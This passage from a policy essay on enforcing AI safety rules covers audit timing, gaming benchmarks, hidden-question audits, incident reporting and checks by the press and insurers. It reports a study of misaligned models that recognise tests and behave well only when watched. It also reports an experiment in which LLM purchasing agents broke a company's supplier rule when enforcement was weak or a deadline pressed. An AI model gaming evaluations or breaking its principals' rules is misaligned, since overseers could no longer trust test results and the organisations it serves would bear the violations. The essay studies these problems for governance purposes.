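| Random | The average rate | Measures a company can switch on and off quickly | Some companies go a long time without a visit |
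| Continuous | That the auditor monitors it all the time | Results that are easy to measure | The company usually supplies the data |
| Resident | That an inspector is always there | Everyday practice and unwritten decisions | Cost, secrecy and capture |

Inspections can be useful even when the company knows the date in advance. A thorough test of an advanced model can take weeks and needs computing power and help from the company's engineers, so inspectors have to arrange it beforehand. Advance notice also matters less if the company has to keep logs that it can't alter later, because an inspector who comes in June can then check whether its monitoring was running in February, or at any other time the logs cover.

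Random inspections can still be partly predictable. Suppose a regulator promises each company exactly one visit a year, in a random month. After the visit, the company knows it won't be inspected again until January, which is five and a half months away on average. The regulator could instead give each company a one-in-twelve chance of a visit every month, regardless of earlier visits. A visit would then be possible in any month, but a company would have a 35 percent chance of getting none in a given year, which the regulator might find hard to explain after an accident.

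Under continuous inspection, there is no inspection date to disclose or keep secret. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes a draft bill by US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to a federal body at least twice a year. This only works for things the verifier can measure. A company may still neglect whatever isn't in the reports, even if every report is checked.

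### When to announce a check

If inspections are scarce enough, telling companies what inspectors will check works better than keeping it secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains this with police who can patrol only some of the roads. If the police are few and hide, drivers will risk speeding everywhere, but if the police announce where they are, drivers will at least slow down there. When there are many police, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, hiding is better because drivers then slow down everywhere.

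Whether a regulator gets more compliance by announcing its checks or keeping them secret depends on how many it can make. Using the same figures, suppose a company has 100 safety duties, saves 4 by skipping any one of them, and faces a penalty of 10 for each skipped duty the regulator finds. If the regulator has staff for 20 checks and picks the duties at random and in secret, the expected penalty for skipping a duty is 2, so the company skips all 100. If the regulator announces the 20 duties, the company performs those 20. With staff for 41 secret checks, the expected penalty rises to 4.1, so the company performs all 100 duties instead of the 41 it would perform if they were announced.

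Lazear applies the argument to exams. Students who find learning hard should know what will be on the test, because they may otherwise give up, while students who learn easily should have to prepare for everything. By analogy, a small regulator might announce thorough checks of the most burdensome duties and check the easier ones at random. The EU's AI Office, with about one evaluator per company, is probably small enough for this approach. It would have to choose the announced duties carefully, because it would in effect be telling companies which others they could neglect.

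An inspector can tell a company the topic of an inspection without telling it the date. The date hardly matters for a test that the company must run before each release, if the records are reliable. But when a company can switch a measure off overnight, it faces only a small risk of inspection on any given day, even if the inspector visits once a year on an unknown date.

### A benchmark for companies that know the schedule

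*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates companies that repeatedly report on themselves, as the EU requires of large online platforms and some AI providers. The 12 rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports. In each round, the company reports a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true score and flags the report when the two scores differ by more than the statistical margin of error. That margin is about 0.03 for a score near 0.5 based on 1,000 cases.

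Each of the five dishonest companies follows a fixed strategy. One reports figures that are two rounds old, another adds 0.05 to every score, and a third reports the most flattering of five estimates. The fourth bases its report on fewer cases when its score is low, and adds 0.05 as well. The fifth adds 0.05 only in rounds it knows the auditor won't check.

Three of the five audit policies differ only in timing. The auditor checks one round, every third round, or four rounds drawn at random. Under the fourth policy, the auditor checks every third round and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The fifth starts with two planned audits, but if either shows a gap above 0.04, the auditor checks every round after that. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor first flags a report.

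| Company | Every third round | Every third round, at least 500 cases | More audits after suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Uses fewer cases and adds 0.05 | Never | 2 | Never |
| Knows the schedule | Never | Never | Never |

The company that knew the schedule escaped under all five policies, because it was honest whenever the auditor checked. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates secret and tested two strategies that didn't require knowing them. A company that added 0.05 in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. One that guessed the dates and was honest only on those dates was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds on average. It could escape only by guessing all four dates correctly, and there are 495 possible combinations.

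However, persistent misreporting is the easiest kind to catch. If a company misreports in only one of the 12 rounds, four secret audits have a 33 percent chance of finding it. The chance rises to 58 percent for two rounds and 97 percent for six. An AI developer that skips one test before a rushed release is closer to the one-round case, and that release could be the dangerous one. To deter this, secret audit dates would need to be combined with a heavy penalty.

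The minimum number of cases lets auditors detect false reports that better timing alone would not reveal. A report based on 100 cases has a margin of error of almost 0.10, so an auditor can't detect a misstatement of 0.05, however frequent the inspections. With 500 cases, the auditor can. But the rule also flags honest companies that have few cases, and it doesn't help against a company that knows the inspection dates.

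Extra audits after suspicion limit how long a known problem can continue. Against the company that always adds 0.05, this policy leaves four rounds unchecked, compared with eight when the auditor checks every third round. Against the company with the small sample, it raises the number of audits to eight, but none produces a formal finding because the gap stays within the margin of error. The company that knows the first dates never arouses suspicion, so it gets no extra audits and ten rounds go unchecked. Combining secret dates, a minimum sample and extra audits would be an obvious next step, but Burnat and Davidson did not test it.

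More auditing also brings more false alarms. An honest company whose figures contain ordinary sampling error had about a 5 percent chance of a false flag at each audit, and between 17 and 20 percent over four audits. A stricter standard of proof kept the total to 6.5 percent or less. But when the auditor checked every third round, the stricter standard delayed the first flag from 2.7 rounds to 4.2 for the company that picks flattering estimates.

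All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the values to make particular weaknesses appear. The benchmark has no profits, fines or other payoffs, and a company carries on unchanged after the auditor catches it. So the benchmark can show which misreporting an audit would find, but not which misreporting a company would choose or whether the audit would deter the company. The auditor also learns the exact truth whenever it checks, which no auditor of an advanced AI system can do.

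### Is the inspected system the one in use?

Even an unannounced inspection can examine the wrong system. AI companies update their models often, may run several versions at once, and add filters and instructions that change how the models behave. A test result applies only to the combination tested, so the auditor needs a record identifying the exact version, including its filters and settings, and a way to confirm later that customers are getting the same one.

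A cryptographic fingerprint can help an auditor check whether a model file has changed. It is a short code computed from the file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The auditor can compare fingerprints months apart without keeping a copy of the model. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show which file is running on the company's servers, so the auditor also needs some access to the servers or to the product that customers use. And someone has to decide how large a change should require a new audit, since auditing every small update would overwhelm the auditors.

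Even the right version of a system may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a coding system is misaligned (that it pursues goals its developer did not intend), and that a misaligned system would write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned drops below 1 in 20,000, provided it behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a misaligned system could always recognise a test and behave well in it, the chance would still be 50 percent. For the same reason, a company's good conduct under a strong auditor is not evidence of how it would behave without one.

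A company can also adapt if it sees what the regulator is checking. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library. According to the summary in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts they found, which spared it the cost of checking advertisers systematically. If this account is right, Meta's conduct closely matches conditional compliance, with knowledge of the regulator's search terms playing the role of knowledge of inspection dates.

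Godinot and colleagues propose a way to hide which questions an auditor uses. Their auditor wants to know whether a system that gives yes-or-no answers, such as one that approves loans, favours one group over another. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions split evenly between two groups, a company could conceal a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. In the new procedure, the company and the auditor agree on a much larger pool of questions. The company answers them all and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of those answers through a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which ones were selected.

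The auditor also needs some check questions for which it already knows the real answers of the system in use, perhaps because it asked them through the public product. If the company changes any of these answers, the auditor knows that the company has manipulated the audit.

In one experiment, Godinot and colleagues used data for predicting whether offenders will reoffend to calculate how many answers a company would have to change to hide half of the difference between racial groups. It would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in the new one. With 50 check questions, the auditor's chance of catching the company would rise from 68 to 90 percent. The chance roughly doubled in many other settings, but sometimes from a very low level. It rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent with hate-speech data in which the smallest group made up 8 percent of the cases.

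This gain depends on how cautious the company is. In the ordinary audit, it knows which answers count and hides only as much as it must. In the reoffending example, it makes 156 changes to remove the entire difference, which protects it against an unlucky selection of questions. If it removed only half, it would change about the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit and be no easier to catch with check questions, but it would fail the audit about half the time. So hiding the questions makes the company either fail more often or become easier to catch, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

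The method also assumes that the pool represents how people use the system. The company knows the whole pool, so good results on it may not carry over outside it. The experiments covered only the fairness of simple yes-or-no classifiers. Testing whether an advanced model could help someone build a weapon involves long tasks and open-ended answers, and the method would need much more work before it could be used for that.

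### Evidence that doesn't wait for a visit

A company can't choose when accidents happen, so incident reports give the regulator information at times nobody planned. But the company can decide whether to report them. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). As described earlier, California's SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in.

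The ASSURE Act (AB 1), a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would change this. It would extend reporting to incidents like those of the summer and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). In Congress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act set a limit of 72 hours. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of that version's four definitions of a critical incident required no harm, so they can cover near misses, which are much more common than disasters. A short deadline leaves a company less time to shape its account, though the first reports will contain more mistakes.

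A conditional complier will report an incident only if it expects hiding it to be worse for the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting does the company 5 units of harm through fines and bad publicity, and that a hidden incident has a 25 percent chance of coming out. The penalty for hiding it then has to be above 20 units. The regulator could also reduce the harm from reporting by treating companies that report promptly more leniently. A flood of trivial reports could bury the serious ones, and *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, counts the way California sorts incident reports among the early choices that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years.

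Employees are the most likely people to reveal an incident that a company has hidden. Suppose 20 of them know that it skipped an important test, and each has a 3 percent chance of telling the regulator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 46 percent. Even with no inspections, that is above the 41 percent that deterred a company with a safe rival in the race example. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report drops to 26 percent, and skipping the test becomes the better choice for the company. Real employees influence one another, so the first disclosure may encourage others, and punishing one employee may silence many.

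This is why a dispute at OpenAI matters for enforcement, whoever is right. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and he said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about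 safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, but a careful outside evaluation requires sharing some of it. If the remaining employees conclude that talking to an evaluator can get them fired, the detection rate will fall even if the company never meant to silence anyone. Clear rules set in advance about what staff may tell an evaluator or regulator would help honest companies too. AB 1 would strengthen the protection that SB 53 already gives whistleblowers.

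But staff can report only what they know. If a company divides its work so that nobody sees all of it, or if everybody thinks a risk is acceptable, staff may have nothing to report. An outside inspector might notice risks that staff have come to overlook.

### Inspectors inside the company

A resident inspector works at the company every day. The company can always see this enforcement but doesn't know which meeting, log or experiment the inspector will look at next. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, and two recent proposals would do something similar for AI.

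Two proposals would place evaluators inside AI companies, though neither was law in early December 2026. The first is the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The second proposal is AB 1, under which California would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for the most advanced models. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators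 and "actual enforcement".

The cost looks modest beside the companies' budgets. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), three would cost $1.2 million, or about 1 percent of the research spending of the smallest developer that AB 1 would cover in this way. Finding evaluators would be harder, because a government needs people who understand the newest systems, and AI companies can usually pay them more. The AI Office has enough evaluators, 36, to place three at each of 12 companies, but that would leave nobody for the rest of its work.

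Companies have a stronger objection, which is that inspections could expose their secrets. A resident inspector may see unreleased research, security weaknesses and perhaps the model weights, and each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak to a rival or a hostile government. Inspectors could read logs and run tests on the company's own machines without taking copies away, and the law could punish leaks severely. The company might still move its most sensitive conversations elsewhere. The method of Godinot and colleagues exposes less, because the auditor learns only the answers to the questions it selects. But an auditor using it couldn't discover that managers had overruled their safety team, which a resident inspector might learn by talking to staff.

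Daily contact also makes capture more likely and gives the company time to learn what its inspector cares about, as restaurants in Florida seemed to do. Rotating inspectors limits both problems but loses the knowledge they have built up of the company's systems.

Outside evaluators can also become dependent on the companies they evaluate. METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the AI companies it works with, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Unless a law required this support, a company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw it, though that doesn't show that the findings are biased. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the industry.

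Who appoints the inspector probably matters more than where the inspector works. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers can choose freely, they will be able to pick lenient auditors, as Gujarat's factories could before the reform.

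A resident's work also needs checking. A second team could arrive without notice a few times a year and repeat some of the resident's tests, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat. The dates would have to be kept secret from both the resident and the company.

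## Can users, the press or insurers do the regulator's work?

Unannounced visits and resident inspectors need staff that many regulators don't have. But a company that cuts corners may also worry that customers will leave, journalists will expose it or insurers will refuse to cover it. If these observers are good enough at catching cut corners, a conditional complier might keep behaving safely even while official enforcement is weak.

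### Users who trust only a good regulator

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which users, developers and regulators each tend to copy their more successful peers. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. In the main example, each adoption earns the developer 4 and brings the regulator 4 in funding, for instance through a tax on sales. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and an enforcing regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on unsafe developers, so developers prefer to be safe if they expect enforcement.

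Regulators have no reason to enforce. Enforcing lowers their payoff by 0.5, and by another 0.5 whenever they punish someone, while their funding stays the same either way. They therefore stop enforcing, however heavy the penalty on developers.

A government could reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. The reward has to be above 1 to cover both costs, and like any bounty, it gives regulators less reason to enforce as violations become rarer. If the reward is 2 and every user adopts, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Regulators therefore still cycle between enforcement and neglect. On average, one regulator in three enforces and two developers in three are safe.

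Users can break the cycle by adopting AI only when the regulator has a good record. A regulator that saves 0.5 by not enforcing then loses its funding of 4, so it keeps enforcing even when every developer is safe and there is nobody to catch. In general, enforcement pays when

F·x + (R − v)·x·(1 − y) > c.

Here F is the funding, x the share of users willing to adopt under a good regulator, R the reward for a catch, v the cost of punishing, y the share of safe developers and c the cost of enforcement. When c is 0.5, the regulator needs no reward. When c is 5, which exceeds the funding of 4, users' trust is no longer enough. Even if every developer is unsafe, the reward then has to be above 1.5 for enforcement to be worthwhile, and the cycle returns. Without discerning users, the reward would have to be above 5.5. The journal version, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026), also concludes that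 conditional trust works only if regulation isn't too expensive.

This mechanism needs a regulator whose income depends on how many people use AI. The EU's AI Office depends on the EU budget for its proposed new posts, so losing users' trust might barely affect it. The model also assumes that users can see the regulator's record without effort. In the version with conditional trust, users can only follow that record or never adopt AI. They can't adopt it without checking the record, though that would be tempting if checking took any effort. Later models by overlapping groups of researchers add this temptation.

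### When the press does the checking

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market without a government. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free outlet whose advice is no better than a coin toss, or pay for an outlet that investigates. In one example, the investigating outlet judges developers correctly 90 percent of the time and costs a user 0.05. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 0.4 from each sale, and safety costs it 0.2.

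With these payoffs, developers do better by being safe only if at least 62.5 percent of users read the good outlet, because only those readers treat safe and unsafe developers differently. If safety costs 0.1 instead, 31 percent is enough. Accuracy matters as much as readership. At the higher cost, an outlet that was right less than 75 percent of the time couldn't keep developers safe even if everyone read it.

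But users will pay for the good outlet only when its advice is likely to change what they do. In the example, this is when between about 12 and 70 percent of developers are unsafe. Below that range, users do better by adopting every product, and above it by adopting none. Once good reporting has made most products safe, users therefore stop paying for advice, developers exploit them, and the advice becomes valuable again.

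Press scrutiny may also never get started. If half of developers are safe at the outset, the example settles into these cycles, but if only 45 percent are safe, it ends with every developer unsafe and no users. In a similar example, 38.6 percent of more than a million starting points led to this collapse. In simulations with small populations, the market could escape the collapse because users and developers occasionally tried something new.

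Real cases suggest that the press is best at handling faults any user can find. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza. The advice spread on social media and then in the news, and Google changed the feature. The press can also uncover hidden practices, but usually with help from insiders. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention contract clauses that kept departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after Vox reported on them using leaked documents.

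Journalists could investigate the regulator instead, which may be easier than judging whether an AI system is safe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) compares the two choices in a model with users, developers, regulators and self-interested commentators. A commentator who investigates gives correct advice, and one who doesn't must guess. If half the guesses are wrong, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than the average of the reputation gained from good advice and the reputation lost from bad advice. Investigating is never worthwhile if no users follow the advice.

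When commentators expose weak regulators, users stay away and the regulator loses its funding, so it has a reason to enforce. If they expose unsafe developers instead, those developers lose their sales even if the regulator does nothing, so the regulator is always better off saving its money. An active press could therefore replace some official enforcement rather than add to it, and would be a poor substitute if journalists saw only some of the dangers.

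### Users who check for themselves

Users can also test what an AI system produces, for example by checking a chatbot's legal citations. In *Trust or Check?*, each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds, and each check lowers the user's payoff. Some users check every round. Others check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then have a 25 percent chance of checking each later round. With a safe developer, they average fewer than five checks instead of ten. If a check reveals unsafe conduct, the user stops using the system.

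A small share of users who check whether a developer is safe can protect those who don't. In the main example, each round of adoption earns the developer 4, safety costs 0.5 and the official penalty is 0.1. A safe developer makes 3.5 a round. An unsafe one makes 3.9 a round from users who never check, but it loses the others after one round, so it averages 0.39 a round from them. Safety is therefore more profitable when more than about 11 percent of users check and the rest adopt blindly.

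But those few users bear the whole cost of checking, and a user who never checks gets the same safe product without that cost. The outcome depends on how much a check costs. When checks cost little, developers quickly became safe, even though the official penalty was only a fifth of what safety cost them. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the market swung between safe and unsafe periods. At a cost of 1, a quarter of what a safe system was worth to the user, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of this, and users left.

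If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, wide use of safe systems is stable even if no users check, so vigilance matters most where official enforcement is weak. Safety also depends on how often people experiment, because random experimentation keeps some users checking after it stops looking worthwhile. In simulations where users and developers learned by trial and error and each check cost 2, 56 percent of developers were still safe when everyone tried a random move 10 percent of the time, but safety collapsed when they did so only 1 percent of the time.

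### When insurers have a reason to look

An insurer loses money when a client it misjudged causes harm, which gives it a stronger reason to look than most users or newspapers have. It can inspect the client, charge more for risky practices or refuse cover. But insurance also weakens the client's own reasons for care, since someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh it. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, so has a commercial interest in the question.)

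In the earlier example, a set of safety tests costs the developer $60 million, including the cost of delay. If, to use more invented figures, skipping them raised the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 0.5 to 1 percent, an insurer covering the whole loss would expect to pay $100 million more a year. If the insurer added that amount to the premium when tests were skipped, the developer would run them. If the policy paid at most $2 billion, the surcharge would be only $10 million, and the developer would skip the tests. Even with full cover, the insurer would have to notice skipped tests at least 60 percent of the time for the expected surcharge to match the cost of testing.

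Trout also finds that large policies and catastrophic risks make insurers work harder, because they can't afford to wait for a few disasters and then adjust their prices. It also helps if the insurer specialises in the risk and has a few big clients. A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its clients, may work best because the clients gain directly from lower losses. Insurers already inspect nuclear power plants. In a US study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

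Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information, and others have settled for superficial checks. Under clear and strict liability, a developer has to pay for a disaster whether or not it was careless, so hiding evidence of carelessness saves it much less.

Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance for the most advanced AI will appear by itself, since overconfident companies are the least likely to buy it. The article proposes a legal requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and that developers could not meet through an insurer they own. Such a requirement seems necessary, because a conditional complier would otherwise choose no insurance or an undemanding insurer. Insurance would then depend on a public authority to enforce the requirement, though checking that a company has a policy is far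 easier than checking its safety work.

### Agreements between rivals

In their article on voluntary agreements, Han and colleagues model two racing companies that can agree to act safely before the race begins. A company can openly refuse and take risks without being punished. It can also sign and cheat, or sign and punish a partner that cheats. Punishment slows down both the cheat and the company that punishes it.

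Whether such an agreement holds depends on how much a company slows itself down by punishing a cheat. In one case, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the honest company still wins. In another, the cheat slows just as much but the punisher's speed falls to zero, so the cheat wins. In the simulations, some companies sign and then cheat when punishment slows the punisher this much. An outside body could punish cheats instead, so that no company would have to give up its own speed to do it.

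In the simulations, companies refuse to sign when the risk of disaster is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, companies that sign and punish cheats become the most common, and at higher risks companies act safely without signing. Han and colleagues see the freedom to refuse as a protection against overregulation. Their view, like the basic race model, leaves out harm to the public.

A rival with the power to punish could replace the auditor for a conditional complier. But in the model, each company can see whether its partner was safe in the previous round, while real developers guard their work closely, especially from rivals. A real agreement would need inspectors that both sides trusted. It would also be fragile, because the companies that sign and punish are safe only if the other side signs too, so a refusal by one important company could restart the race.

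### Who would notice a skipped test?

If a developer skips its tests of whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, users who check the model's ordinary answers will find nothing wrong, because those answers look the same as before. A journalist would need a leak to find out. An insurer, or a rival that had an agreement with the developer, could demand the test records, but it would need experts to judge them and access to the model to confirm them, and would then be doing an auditor's job.

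The observer also needs a reason to pay for monitoring. Users have one when a fault would hurt them, and insurers have one for losses up to the policy limit. Neither has much reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave society-wide harm out of their model, so its hopeful results apply to harms like those from a faulty health chatbot and offer little evidence about catastrophes.

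These observers can still help a weak regulator. Suppose the regulator catches 20 percent of unsafe companies, and other observers independently catch 28 percent of those it misses. The combined detection rate is about 42 percent, just above the 41 percent that deterred a company with a safe rival in the race example. This works only if exposure by a journalist or an insurer leads to the same penalty, and if the regulator doesn't reduce its own effort because others are watching. If it stopped looking, the rate would fall to 28 percent and the company would cut corners again.

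### Language models in the players' seats

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used language models instead of equations to study the model of users, developers and regulators. They gave its payoffs to GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three copies of the same language model played the three roles for either one round or ten, without communicating.

The results depended heavily on the model used. In single-round games, letting users trust conditionally made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant. With Mistral Large, the usual result was that the user refused to adopt, the developer was unsafe and the regulator didn't enforce. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperated less at first and then recovered. We can't learn much about companies from results that reverse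 when the researcher changes the model. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models' answers reflect both the payoffs and attitudes picked up from training data. Both models are also old now.

A test from August 2026 comes closer to conditional compliance, because it varied what the AI was told about enforcement. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in an imaginary company. The firmest version of the company's environmental rule required a certified supplier for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Some instructions mentioned no penalty, while others described a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, or larger fines with likelier audits. The $2,400 fine only equalled the saving and would probably not be imposed, so breaking the rule was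 cheaper on average.

The next table shows how often five of the more sensitive models chose a certified supplier. The neutral wording said only that a regulation covered such purchases.

| Model | Firm wording, no penalty mentioned | Firm wording, weak enforcement | Neutral wording, no penalty mentioned | Neutral wording, weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
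| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

With the firm wording, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 percent compliance when the instructions described strong enforcement. Under weak enforcement and neutral wording, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent when it was told that the authorities had fined another company. Enforcement hardly affected other models. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, complied every time in both no-penalty versions and under weak enforcement with the firm wording. Each model's compliance across all wordings and levels of enforcement ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. Each combination had at most 25 usable trials, so the figure for any one combination could be off by about 10 percentage points either way.

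Gemini's response to weak and strong enforcement resembles conditional compliance. But it followed the firmly worded rule perfectly when nobody mentioned a penalty, and mentioning a weak one made it comply less. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres where a fine for late pickups led to more of them, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. A company that cared only about the expected penalty would not behave this way, because even a small fine would deter it more than none.

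The assistants had no money to lose and faced no real audit. They learned about enforcement from a sentence or two in their instructions, whereas a company has years of experience with its regulator and can ask its lawyers how seriously to take a threat. Time pressure also outweighed the effect of enforcement. Under neutral wording and weak enforcement, every model's compliance fell to 9 percent or less when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. The test is evidence about how these models follow instructions. A company that let one do its purchasing might break rules more often without any manager deciding to, but the test can't show how the managers of an AI company would respond to a weaker regulator.
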